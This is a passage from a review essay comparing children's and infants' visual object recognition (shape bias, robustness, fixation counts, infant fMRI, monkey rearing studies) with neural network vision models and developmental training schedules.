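Shape bias was 0.88 at ages 4 to 6 and rose gradually to 0.97 in adults. VGG-19 scored 0.08 and ResNeXt 0.26. Networks trained on more data scored higher, with 0.57 for BiT-M and 0.56 for SWSL, but SWAG, which had the largest dataset, scored lower than those two. The paper gives SWAG a shape bias of 0.45 and a texture bias of 0.65, which cannot both be right because the two should add up to 1. Whichever figure is correct, SWAG's shape bias is well below that of children aged 4 to 6.

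The score has weaknesses. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) points out that the algorithm used to make the images, which transfers the style of one picture onto the content of another, separates shape from texture imperfectly. The formula also leaves out every answer that matches neither shape nor texture, so a network that gave ten shape answers, two texture answers and 88 wrong ones would score 0.83. The difference between 0.26 and 0.88 is too large for these problems to explain easily, but small differences between networks are less reliable.

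Children's reliance on overall shape may itself be partly learned. Pereira and Smith studied toddlers between 18 and 24 months and found that the less advanced ones recognised objects by individual features and parts. How toddlers recognised objects was strongly linked to how many object names they could say. Learning names might draw attention to shape, or seeing shape better might make names easier to learn. Either way, a strong shape bias at four is poor evidence that it was there from the start. Object recognition may also change later in childhood. *Earlier Development of Analytical than Holistic Object Recognition in Adolescence* found that at ages 7 to 11, earlier exposure to an object helped children recognise it through its parts, with no sign of help through its whole form. The shape score would not detect this difference, because both kinds of recognition use shape.

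Huber and colleagues therefore also asked whether observers fail on the same pictures. Two observers who are each right 60% of the time will agree by chance on 52% of pictures, because both are right on 36% and both wrong on 16%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two agreed on 70% of pictures, κ would be 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. For distorted pictures in the noise experiment, κ averaged 0.36 between people of different ages and 0.13 between people and networks. Adults tend to misidentify the same pictures as five-year-olds, but a five-year-old's errors are much less useful for predicting which pictures a network will misidentify. Children and adults appear to recognise objects in similar ways, while networks with similar total scores appear to do so in a partly different way.

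### How many images a child has looked at

A child could have acquired all this through a great deal of looking. To estimate how much, Huber and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot and take in most of their information. By their calculation a child of just over five has been awake for 99.4 million seconds. Children of that age hold each fixation for about 390 milliseconds when looking at pictures, which makes 2.56 fixations a second:

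99.4 million × 2.56 ≈ 254 million fixations

For adults, the team extrapolated a fixation duration of 292 milliseconds, or 3.42 fixations a second. The waking time is probably too high for young children, because it implies 14.7 hours awake a day from birth. Using the 4,000 hours a year from the label count instead would cut the five-year-old's total by about a quarter.

Successive fixations often land on much the same scene, so the team also made three lower estimates by dividing the number of fixations by 3, 24 and 60. They describe the last as one new image a minute, but for a five-year-old it works out at one every 23 seconds. The bottom row of the table below uses one new image a minute.

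| Rate of new images | Age 5 | Age 14 | Age 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fixation | 254 million | 779 million | 2,024 million |
| About every second | 85 million | 259 million | 675 million |
| About every eight seconds | 11 million | 32 million | 84 million |
| Every minute | 1.7 million | 4.5 million | 9.9 million |

Counting repeats, ResNeXt was trained on 115 million images, BiT-M on 420 million, SWSL on 978 million and SWAG on 7.2 billion. To compare robustness, the team averaged accuracy over the two stronger levels of noise and of eidolon distortion. The youngest children scored 43%, those aged 7 to 9 scored 56%, and those aged 13 to 15 scored 64%. ResNeXt scored 28%, BiT-M 51%, SWSL 49% and SWAG 66%.

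Under all the assumptions in the table, people reach SWAG's level with fewer images. By the highest estimate, a 14-year-old has seen 779 million images, while SWAG was trained on 7.2 billion, about nine times as many. Even SWAG's 3.6 billion distinct images exceed the largest estimate for an adult. Children also needed fewer images than SWSL, since those aged 7 to 9 were more robust than it was after at most 405 million fixations.

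The claim that children need less data does not hold when the comparison is with ImageNet. The youngest children were more robust than ResNeXt, but even at one new image a minute they had seen more than the 1.28 million images in ImageNet, and at one per fixation they had seen more than 115 million. BiT-M was trained on 14 million distinct images, about as many as a child of six or seven has seen at one every eight seconds, and its robustness is similar to that child's. The shape scores and the patterns of error do not depend on these counts.

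Counting video frames would also change the result for SWAG. At 30 frames a second, a 14-year-old has seen about 8 billion, more than SWAG's total. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that a child's continuous view of the world may be more informative than the same number of web photographs. People also choose where to look, and *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* reports that toddlers' choices help a learner without labels. Huber and colleagues also suggest that people inherit useful inductive biases, and that the brain makes extra training data by recombining memories during sleep. An experiment that starts at age four cannot distinguish between these explanations, because by then a child has been using an inherited visual system for years.

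### Outlines shown for a tenth of a second

Slightly younger children can recognize objects from much less of the picture. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, tested 128 children aged 3 to 5 on line drawings of objects. A third saw complete outlines, a third saw outlines with disturbed contours, and the rest saw outlines with pieces missing. Each drawing appeared for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a mask before and after it, and the child chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

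Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance in all conditions and at all durations. Three-year-olds did so at every duration when the outline was complete, but they were reliably above chance only at 200 milliseconds with disturbed contours and only at 250 milliseconds with missing pieces. Brief exposures may still reduce children's performance when the task is harder. In *How much can children see and report about their experience*, children of five and six performed near the adult level on natural scenes shown for 267 milliseconds, but 133 milliseconds may have been too short.

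Ayzenberg and Lourenco gave the same drawings to several networks. Some had a first stage modelled on V1, with or without recurrent connections, and were trained on 1.5 million everyday photographs or on a version of them with altered textures. Two others were large models built for performance. Because the drawings were unlike the networks' training photographs, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each network's features, using 5 to 300 photographs of each object. They tried six kinds of classifier and kept the best result, which favours the networks.

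The networks mostly matched only the youngest children, and only at the shortest exposures or with pieces of the outline missing. They rarely matched four- or five-year-olds. Recurrent connections and varied training textures generally helped. A recurrent network with 55 million parameters did as well as or better than one with 198 million that had trained on 14 million images. Built-in structure can therefore make up for some missing training data, at least in this task.

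The full study, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (Ayzenberg, Sener and colleagues, 2025), also reports that some models matched the children, but only after training on more examples of objects than a child could experience. Temple University (2025) quotes Ayzenberg's conclusion that human vision is "far more data efficient than current AI". This conclusion agrees with the fixation estimate for the largest networks and, like that estimate, depends on what counts as one example.

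### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

The networks in these comparisons date from 2022 or earlier, except some in the full Ayzenberg study, and robustness has become harder to summarise since. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) added grain to images and tested ten commercial models that take both pictures and text. The noise changed each model's accuracy far less than accuracy differed between models. However, the questions tested spatial and physical reasoning, so the result is little direct evidence about naming objects. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reviews other tests in which distortions can still make such models fragile. *Robust Onion* (2026) studied detectors that find objects from a written description and traced their robustness mainly to the visual part of the system. Once noise had damaged the visual features, language did little to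 restore them.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision encoders, the networks that turn an image into features, still rely more on texture than on shape. Guidance from language during training shifted them markedly towards shape. This is similar to the link between toddlers' vocabulary and their use of shape, although a network's training signal is a poor model of how a toddler hears words.

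In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report that networks usually have a shape bias between 0.2 and 0.4, whatever their architecture or amount of data. They also tested the commercial models of early 2025 on images in which the arrangement of a natural scene forms a hidden shape, and the models found the shape in 12 to 21% of them. Newer models have since replaced those, so the scores don't show what the best systems can do now. Lu and colleagues also trained a network of ordinary size to be nearly as shape-biased as people by changing how its images looked as training went on, without using a larger dataset.

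### Starting with poor vision

Newborns see little fine detail, faint contrast or colour, and these abilities mature at different rates. Networks usually train on sharp, full-colour photographs from the start. Seeing poorly at first and better later may explain children's robustness without any inherited knowledge of objects.

Vogelsang and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed this for faces. They started from children born with dense cataracts that are treated late. These children begin to see with much better acuity than a newborn has, and many have lasting trouble recognising faces. The team trained convolutional networks on faces under several schedules. According to Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), the team blurred the images to simulate a newborn's acuity, which is below 20/600. A person with 20/600 vision must be 20 feet away to see what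 someone with normal sight sees from 600.

The proposed explanation is that blur removes fine detail such as skin texture, so the network has to tell faces apart by differences spread over a wider area, such as the spacing of the eyes and mouth. It therefore learns filters that cover wider areas. When sharp images are introduced, training adjusts these filters, and some of the wide ones remain. A network that starts with sharp images can reduce its errors using fine detail, so it is less likely to develop wide filters. Healio (2019) reports that starting with blurred images produced filters that combined information over larger areas, and that the network then generalised better across resolutions.

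Katzhendler and Weinshall note that the tests used images with various amounts of blur, which favours a network that has trained on blur. The benefit has also been hard to extend beyond faces. Jang and Tong (2021) reduced the blur gradually during training and found lasting robustness to blur for faces but not for objects. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* reports that Avberšek and colleagues found the advantage lasted only if blurred images stayed in the training set, although its own network did benefit from early blur. *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* also found an advantage, though incomplete, in going from blurred to clear images.

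Training on blurred images may help even if the levels of blur come in no particular order. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* describes a network that Jang and Tong later trained on images with five levels of blur mixed at random. This made the network more robust to noise and a closer match to human vision. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* points out that people also see blurred images throughout their lives, whenever something is out of focus or far from the centre of gaze.

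### Contrast, colour and the order of training

Lu and colleagues simulated three aspects of development from birth to age 25. They reduced blur according to measurements of acuity at each age. They mixed each image with its grey version in proportions that followed the growth of colour vision:

imageₜ = (1 − Sₜ) × grey + Sₜ × colour

where Sₜ rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. For contrast, they split the image into patterns of coarser and finer detail and removed any pattern weaker than a threshold, which fell as the simulated child grew older. In the main schedule two months of development passed in each round of training.

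A network called ResNet-50 was trained to categorise 1.5 million labelled photographs. With ordinary training, its shape bias was 0.34 and its accuracy on normal images was 63%. One training schedule raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65%. Another raised shape bias to 0.90, within the human range, but lowered accuracy somewhat. An intermediate schedule reached a shape bias of 0.83 and lost about four points of accuracy. In severe noise, blur or bad weather, a network trained this way was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one. A counterpart of the network with a shape bias of 0.90, trained on ImageNet, found the hidden shapes in 36% of scenes, compared with 9% for ordinary training.

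In the main test of separate factors, all three together gave a shape bias of 0.85, contrast alone 0.73, and blur alone 0.41. The sharpening of vision, which earlier work emphasised, was therefore a minor cause of the shape bias in these networks. Blur removes fine patterns but leaves faint coarse ones, which carry little information about shape. The contrast threshold removes those too, leaving mainly the strong patterns that form an object's overall structure.

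Lu and colleagues also presented the same degraded images in random order. The network trained in the natural order chose by shape more often, especially in the middle and later parts of training, so the order has an effect beyond the variety of images. The strength of this effect in a real infant is uncertain, because three adjustable numbers set the schedule's speed and severity. The team tried a range of values on a smaller dataset and chose settings partly for their shape bias. Shape bias also rose when they applied those settings unchanged to larger datasets and other architectures, so the result is not confined to the case they tuned.

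The main networks still learned from labels, although Lu and colleagues found the same pattern of shape bias in self-supervised networks. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, removed labels from all of this training. Their networks watched videos of about 4,500 objects from ten categories and learned to give similar responses to neighbouring frames. The images went from nearly grey to coloured and from blurred to sharp in five stages. The team used labels only afterwards, to train one added layer that tested what the network had learned.

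The measure was corruption error, which averages mistakes over 15 kinds of distortion, so lower is better. For colour alone, training only on full-colour images gave 90.8, mixing the stages at random 87.3, and the natural order 84.8. More than half of the gain came from including greyer images rather than from their order. Reversing the order was worst, at 94.1. Combining the colour and blur schedules with learning from neighbouring frames reduced the error to 72.0. Training only on the first, poor-vision stage of either schedule did worse than the full sequence.

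Cai and colleagues also trained four networks on footage from a child's head camera, using the developmental schedule for the first 30% of training and ordinary images after that. On distorted ImageNet pictures, three of the networks did better than with standard training and the fourth did equally well. Shape bias improved less, ranging from 0.19 to 0.45 with the developmental schedule and from 0.19 to 0.41 without it. The test covered three categories and defined the score slightly differently, so these figures are not exactly comparable with the children's 0.88, but they make the paper's term "human-like" hard to justify. One network also recognised fewer silhouettes with the developmental schedule, 41% compared with 54%.

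Cai and colleagues go further and take the gradual appearance of depth perception in their network as a sign that depth perception is not innate in infants. This does not follow, because the network shows only that depth perception can be learned from experience, and infants might still inherit it. Similarly, the simulations show that training on ordered visual input can produce some of children's robustness, but they do not show whether children acquire it that way.

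### Where the schedule comes from

If children are robust because they see coarse patterns before fine ones, something must set that order without anyone arranging it. According to Lu and colleagues, early vision is limited by the immaturity of both the retina and the cortex, which mature over months and years.

The cataract patients are evidence that part of this timetable is innate. They had little or no patterned vision before surgery, yet they begin to see with better acuity than a newborn. Cai and colleagues add that such children start with mature cone cells, the receptors for colour. Some of the maturation must therefore have happened without normal sight. Experience may still affect the rest, particularly in the cortex.

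In *The Effect of Low Acuity in Infancy*, Dineen, O'Doherty and colleagues describe low acuity as a possible inductive bias. Low acuity contains no information about cups or faces, but it changes what the brain has to learn from, much as an inherited preference for faces would. Encoding it would also take very little of a genome, since the simulation needed only three smooth curves and a few settings. An account based on the order of experience therefore does not require inherited knowledge of objects, but it does depend on an inherited timetable for the development of the eye and brain.

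## What newborn and infant brains already distinguish

Newborns have had only minutes or days to learn to see, compared with years for children of three or four, so anything they can tell apart owes little to visual experience. They cannot point at icons or follow instructions, so researchers infer what they distinguish from where they look and, more recently, from brain scans of awake babies.

### Face-like patterns in the first hours

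In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved head-shaped patterns slowly past babies who were minutes old and measured how far each baby turned to follow them. The babies followed a schematic face further than a scrambled face or a blank outline. Mark Johnson and colleagues confirmed the preference in 1991. *Origins of Knowledge* summarises this work as showing that newborns follow two eye-like spots above a mouth-like spot better than the same pattern upside down, scrambled features, a blank shape or a top-heavy pattern.

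Even a baby a few minutes old may have glimpsed a face. Animals that hatch from eggs allow a stricter test because experimenters can keep them from seeing any faces first. *Face detection mechanisms* reports that newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face also prefer face-like patterns. Tortoises do not care for their young, so their preference probably did not evolve to help hatchlings find a parent.

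The best-known explanation of human newborns' preference for faces involves two processes, Conspec and Conlearn. According to *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, Conspec is a detector below the cortex that responds to the coarse arrangement of a face and directs the baby's attention to it. Conlearn is a cortical mechanism that gradually specialises in recognising faces by learning from those the baby attends to because of Conspec. *Face processing in animal models* lists three simple characteristics that may attract newborns: an oval outline, more features in the upper half, and the right pattern of light and dark. Newborns should be able to detect all three despite their blurred vision.

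Other researchers doubt that newborns have a detector for faces. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes the main alternative, in which babies prefer patterns with more elements at the top. The part of the retina that covers the upper visual field may have more receptors, so a top-heavy pattern would be a stronger stimulus. In one experiment, newborns preferred top-heavy patterns whether or not the patterns formed a face. This result conflicts with the tracking experiments, where babies followed a face better than a top-heavy pattern. The two sets of experiments used different displays, so they may not have measured the same preference.

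By three months, infants still prefer faces but no longer prefer top-heavy geometric patterns, according to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*. Both explanations are consistent with this change, because by then the cortex has had three months to learn from faces.

The dispute is about how much information an infant inherits. A face detector contains a little information about faces, whereas a preference for top-heavy patterns contains none. A genome could probably specify that preference in fewer than the 400 bits of a small face template. Either would give a general learning rule plenty of faces to learn from. Newborn behaviour is therefore good evidence for an innate bias of attention, but it does not show that newborns have a cortical system for recognising faces.

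### A rod behind a block

The best-known early experiment on how infants perceive objects supports core knowledge, the view that infants start with a few built-in expectations about objects. In *Perception of partly occluded objects in infancy* (1983), Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. After repeating the display until the infants lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them.

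Infants usually look longer at something new. After watching a rod move behind a block that hid its middle, infants looked longer at two separate pieces than at a whole rod, which suggests that they had taken the visible ends to belong to a single rod. They showed no such preference when the rod had been stationary, so their perception of one object seemed to depend on the ends moving together.

In 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues tried a similar experiment with newborns, who looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen only the two visible pieces before. Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin later found that two-month-olds could perceive a single rod if the block hid less of it. The ability thus seems to appear some weeks after birth. It could come from experience or from the maturing of the parts of the brain that detect motion.

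An infant who groups parts by their movement can separate a cup from the table behind it without hearing the word "cup". This would help with recognition, because the infant would know which parts of the scene to learn about together. The infant would not learn from this grouping that two different cups are the same kind of thing.

### Face, scene and body regions

Looking times can show that an infant distinguishes two displays, but not which part of the brain distinguishes them. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, and can locate a response to within a few millimetres. In adults, fMRI shows patches of cortex that respond more to one category than to others. The best known of these category-selective regions are the fusiform face area, the parahippocampal place area, which responds most to scenes, and the extrastriate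 body area.

Awake infants are hard to scan because they move, fuss and fall asleep. In *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, Deen, Richardson and colleagues (2017) scanned 17 infants and obtained usable data from nine, mostly aged four to six months. The infants watched short films of faces, scenes, bodies and objects. In eight of the nine, some regions responded more to faces than to scenes and others did the reverse, in much the same places as in adults.

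A region that responds more strongly to faces than to scenes may respond just as strongly to objects such as toys. In the six infants with enough data for this comparison, Deen and colleagues found no region that responded reliably more to faces or to scenes than to objects. The scans were good enough to detect stronger responses to objects than to either category. They concluded that infants have the large-scale layout of adult visual cortex but lack its highly selective regions.

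Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2021) changed this conclusion by scanning infants aged two to nine months with a new, better coil. In *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway*, they reported responses selective for faces, scenes and bodies in the locations of the three adult regions named above, with objects among the comparison categories. They found no significant selectivity in four other regions that are selective in adults. *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, a later analysis of 65 infants, reported a face-selective response even in the youngest. Deen's team probably missed these responses because it scanned few infants with a less sensitive method, although the responses may also be weaker than in adults.

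*The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* (Kamps, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) extended the result to all three regions that adults use for scenes. The team saw 64 infants over 102 visits, kept 17 in the analysis, and added 15 from the earlier study. For each infant, the researchers used part of the data to find the 5% of points in a search area that responded most to scenes, then tested those points on the rest of the data, so that the response used to choose a region was not also used as evidence. All three regions responded more strongly to scenes than to the other categories, even in infants who could not yet crawl, so infants do not need to find their own way around before these regions develop.

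Kamps and colleagues also estimated how much the infants had seen by texting 222 parents at random times to ask whether their child was awake and had recently been moving. The younger half of the infants in the scanner, who averaged 3.7 months old, had probably spent about 286 waking hours in motion, including 147 facing forwards. Almost all of this motion was passive, in prams or in someone's arms.

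These figures limit how much experience of movement the regions could have needed, but they understate the infants' experience of scenes, because an infant lying in a cot also sees a room. At 4,000 waking hours a year, an infant of 3.7 months has been awake for about 1,240 hours, though the true total is lower because very young infants sleep more. Kamps and colleagues found no reliable change in selectivity with age, which counts against slow learning, but they warn that measurements of individual infants are too noisy to rule out slow learning.

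Electrical recordings from the scalp suggest that infants begin to distinguish faces later. Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, found responses to faces only after four months. Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, describe the evidence from younger infants as mixed, especially when images appear in quick succession. In their experiment, each image lasted 167 milliseconds and every sixth image was a face, so a brain response that recurred once a second would show that the infant distinguished faces from the other images.

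Speed may explain some of the disagreement. In *Slow vision as a developmental feature*, Hochmann, Spriet and Papeo (2026) propose that the main stages of visual processing are in place early, possibly at birth, but that signals take longer to travel and combine in an immature brain. An infant might then distinguish a face in an 18-second block of film but not when pictures change six times a second. Young children also did worse with very brief exposures when a drawing was incomplete. Failure in a fast test is therefore weak evidence that a young brain lacks the category.

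### Maps before face patches in newborn monkeys

Scans of newborn monkeys can show what comes before these regions. In *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2017) scanned two macaques at 10 and 18 days old to look for retinotopic maps, in which neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring points in the cortex. In adults, such maps cover V1 and many later areas.

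Researchers usually find a map by showing a pattern at one place after another while the animal keeps its eyes still, which a newborn cannot do. Pictures also produced almost no measurable fMRI response in these monkeys beyond the thalamus and part of V1. Electrodes detect responses in the cortex of infant monkeys, so the lack of fMRI response may reflect an immature blood supply or metabolism rather than unresponsive neurons.

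Arcaro and Livingstone instead used fluctuations in activity that occur when no picture is shown. They mapped the same two monkeys conventionally after the age of 18 months and aligned these maps with the newborn scans. They divided V1 into eight bands, from the centre of gaze out to 10 degrees. For each point elsewhere in the visual cortex, they found the band whose fluctuations it followed most closely. If activity at a point in IT cortex rose and fell with activity in the central band of V1, they inferred that the point represented the centre of gaze.

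The inferred positions differed from those in the later maps by 2.2 degrees on average. The same method gave an error of 1.4 degrees when the monkeys were about three years old. Two positions chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 10 degrees would differ by 3.3 degrees on average, so the newborn maps contain real but coarse information. Other analyses distinguished 16 visual areas and separated the ventral stream from the dorsal stream, which runs towards the top of the brain. A simulation of the scanner's blurring could not account for these patterns.

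The part of IT that would later contain a face patch already represented mainly the centre of gaze, but it had no detectable preference for faces. Face patches appeared in these animals at about 200 days. The delay was not due to a lack of faces to look at, because the four infants in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, including the two mapped as newborns, lived with their mothers and among other monkeys for the first four to six months.

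Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, explain how part of a map of the visual field could become a face region. Neurons that represent the centre of gaze respond to small areas and tend to respond best to fine detail and short, curved contours, while those that represent the periphery respond best to coarser patterns and long, straight contours. Infants look directly at faces, which are full of curves, so face images strongly activate the central part of the map. Cells there might respond at first to anything round, including clocks, and become more selective as faces keep appearing. On this account, the genome and spontaneous activity provide the map and a sequence of areas, and the face category comes from experience. As evidence for the role of experience, they cite monkeys they raised without sight of faces, which did not develop face patches.

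The human scans are harder to reconcile with this account. By a common rule of thumb, macaque vision matures about four times as fast as human vision, so 200 days in a monkey corresponds to more than two years in a child. Yet human infants have face-selective responses before nine months. Arcaro and Livingstone suggest that the early responses to films of faces in both species come from simpler visual properties, such as the amount of movement in different parts of the picture. Their infant monkeys also responded differently to films of faces and films of scenes well before they responded differently to faces and objects.

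Several results, mainly for scenes, count against the explanation that infants' category responses reflect only simple visual features. Kosakowski and colleagues report that early maps of simple features did not account for the category-selective responses they found. Kamps and colleagues measured fine detail, right angles and movement in their films, and none of these explained the response in scene regions once they had taken category into account. When they removed the signal from early visual cortex, the preference for scenes weakened but remained significant in the combined group of 32 infants, though not in the 17 new infants alone. The question is more open for faces, since Deen and colleagues found that simple features and category predicted similar responses in the face regions they studied.

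The monkey result also depends on what fMRI can detect. Arcaro and Livingstone mention face-selective neurons in macaques five and a half weeks old, months before the patches appear on a scan. Scattered neurons may become selective before enough of them cluster to form a visible patch.

*Neural Sensitivity to Radial Frequency Patterns in the Visual Cortex* (Rodríguez Deliz, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports electrode recordings from V1, V2, V4 and posterior IT in three macaques between 19 and 54 weeks old. The monkeys saw circles with regular bumps in their outlines, a pattern that can be recognised only by combining information from around the whole outline. V4 neurons reliably represented this overall shape at the youngest age tested, about 133 days, but V1 neurons did not. The middle of the ventral stream can therefore represent whole shapes about two months before face patches usually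 appear on scans. However, the monkeys had already seen many shapes by that age, so this ability may depend partly on experience.

### Twelve categories at two months

Studies of faces and scenes cannot show whether infants also distinguish ordinary objects. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues tested this with a much larger group in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (2026). They scanned 130 infants in Dublin at about two months and about half of them again at nine months. After excluding scans with too much movement, they had 101 infants at two months and 44 at nine months, along with 17 adults.

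The infants saw three pictures from each of 12 categories: cats, crabs, birds, squirrels, rubber ducks, dishware, food, towels, trees, fences, shopping carts and supermarket shelves. The team left out human faces, for which people may have specialised mechanisms. Each picture had its background removed and appeared for three seconds, doubling in size while nursery rhymes played through headphones.

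In their version of representational similarity analysis, the team correlated the brain pattern each picture produced in one infant with the patterns all the pictures produced in another, so a similarity counted only if different infants shared it. They then tested whether two pictures of cats produced more similar patterns than a cat and a fence did, after allowing for differences in size, elongation, colour and compactness.

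At two months, response patterns in the ventral visual cortex, which covers the later part of the ventral stream on the underside of the brain, separated the 12 categories. They also separated animate from inanimate things about as strongly. Both distinctions became stronger during the first year. The table gives correlations between the brain's responses in this region and the pattern that each distinction would produce.

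| Distinction | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture and another | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Animate and inanimate | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Large and small inanimate objects | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The whole set of similarities in this region correlated with that of adults at 0.58 at two months and 0.65 at nine months.

These results describe infants as a group, and the scans cannot show what a particular baby's brain distinguishes. At two months, the average correlation between two infants' patterns in this region was at most about 0.008 for any pair of pictures. The structure was visible only in an average over more than 14,000 pairs of scans. That average was fairly reliable, with a correlation of 0.74 between two halves of the sample after correction for their smaller size. But an infant's own patterns at two and nine months were no more alike than those of two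 different infants.

The word "animate" may also imply more than the infants knew. At every age the brain responses grouped the rubber duck with the animals, so the distinction seems to depend on looking like an animal rather than being alive. The animals presumably had eyes and heads, and controlling for four simple measures of shape and colour would not remove all the visual features they share. O'Doherty told The Transmitter that the study shows infants can distinguish a cat but leaves open whether they know what a cat is.

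Lateral occipitotemporal cortex, on the side of the brain, by contrast showed no organisation by category or animacy in infants. In adults it responds strongly to whole objects, and it overlaps the area that DiCarlo and colleagues suggest as the human counterpart of monkey IT. The pattern of similarities between its responses to different pictures correlated with the adult pattern at only 0.12 at two months and 0.30 at nine months. The scanner's signal there was about as clean as in early visual cortex, so O'Doherty and colleagues think the region really did not respond consistently to the differences between pictures.

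O'Doherty raised the possibility in The Transmitter that the region might still have had structure that differed from one infant to the next. The region is also active. In the combined sample of Kamps and colleagues, a nearby lateral area responded more to objects, faces and bodies than to scenes. The region may detect that an object is present before it distinguishes one object from another. O'Doherty's co-author Rhodri Cusack suggests that it develops later because it depends on reaching and grasping. In *Development of visual object recognition*, Ayzenberg and Behrmann also conclude that infants seem to recognise objects using different neural mechanisms from those used later in life.

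O'Doherty and colleagues take the late development of this region as evidence that vision does not simply mature from early areas to later ones. But their figures show that order within the ventral stream. At two months, V1 was already close to the adult pattern, with a correlation of 0.79, while one later ventral area reached only 0.42. *Awake Infant fMRI and Deep Neural Network Models Reveal Hierarchical Development* (Dineen, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same project, compared infants with networks trained on images blurred to different degrees. V1 resembled adult V1 at two months, but later ventral areas were still immature at nine months, and the team calls this development hierarchical. Both descriptions can be right, because a later area may distinguish cats from fences well before its sensitivity to coarse and fine features is fully adult.

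### What the match with a trained network means

O'Doherty and colleagues tested three versions of AlexNet on the same 36 pictures: one with random weights, one trained with labels, and one trained without labels by contrastive learning. For each layer, they measured how similar the responses to different pictures were, then compared these similarities with those in the infants' brains.

Both trained networks matched the brain better than the untrained one at every age. Early visual cortex most resembled the early layers, and ventral visual cortex most resembled the deep layers. The untrained network matched early visual cortex better in infants than in adults, as one might expect of a less experienced brain.

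Training gave AlexNet features that separate animals from furniture. An infant could have acquired similar features by looking around for two months, or could have inherited the wiring that produces them. O’Doherty and colleagues correctly state in their abstract that such features "can be learned from the statistics of visual input", but the result does not establish that infants do learn them.

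A network with random weights is also a poor stand-in for an inherited brain, because evolution could have arranged a newborn's connections, while the network's are random apart from the design of its layers. The networks that Shuvaev and colleagues generated from a small artificial genome, for example, could recognise most digits before any training of their own. A brain with useful innate wiring would probably resemble a trained network more than a random one, so both explanations predict the better match with trained networks.

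The comparison is also weak evidence about the role of labels, because the networks trained with and without them showed much the same pattern of correspondence with infants. Some layers of the unlabelled network matched ventral cortex better in infants than in adults, though, which O'Doherty and colleagues take as a hint that different ways of learning suit different ages. The infants' age is more informative, because two-month-olds do not understand words. Whatever combination of inheritance and experience lets them separate the 12 categories cannot have depended on names.

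### Two months of seeing

Experience alone could still have been enough. The infants in the younger group had a median age of 2.3 months, which at 4,000 waking hours a year comes to about 780 hours, or 2.8 million seconds. Half of that is still more than one second for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. Some infants had more visual experience than their stated age suggests, because the team counted age from the due date and included babies born early. The main results held when the team excluded those babies.

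Two-month-olds see poorly, however, and most have probably not looked closely at a crab or a squirrel. Learning could still explain the result if the features that separate these animals from fences and towels, such as eyes and a rounded outline, also occur in the people and household objects that infants see.

O'Doherty and colleagues consider whether infants learn these distinctions within two months or whether a biological mechanism lets the ventral cortex distinguish categories from birth. They lean towards a combination, in which a rough innate responsiveness to categories makes it easier to learn the details of one's own surroundings. They favour this view because such distinct responses appear while vision is still so poor, which makes rapid learning less likely. But no one knows how much an efficient learner could extract from 780 hours of blurred images. Infants scanned at birth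 would have had less time to learn the distinctions, though results from newborn macaques suggest that fMRI might detect little response to pictures at that age.

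## Animals reared with controlled visual experience, and people blind from birth

A rearing experiment can separate inheritance from experience in a way that a scan of a two-month-old cannot, because researchers control what the young animal sees. If an ability appears in an animal that has never had the relevant experience, the ability does not depend on that experience. Researchers cannot run such experiments on human infants, so the evidence comes from monkeys, newly hatched chicks, and people who were blind from birth, whether for months or for life.

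The absence of an ability is harder to interpret. In the 1960s Hubel and Wiesel found that neurons in a kitten's V1 respond to both eyes from the start, but that almost all of them stop responding to an eye kept closed for the next few months. Anyone who examined only the older cat might conclude that the connections had never formed. Deprivation also changes what an animal looks at, so the brain of a monkey that never sees a face may differ from a normal monkey's because of what it saw instead as well as what it missed.

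### Monkeys raised without faces

In 2008 Yoichi Sugita reported on ten Japanese macaques raised by masked human caregivers so that they saw no faces for their first 6, 12 or 24 months. When then shown photographs, the monkeys preferred both human and monkey faces to objects, and could tell individual faces of either species apart. After a month of seeing only human or only monkey faces, they were good at distinguishing faces of that species but had difficulty with the other. *Face processing in animal models* treats this as evidence for an innate response to faces in general, which experience then narrows.

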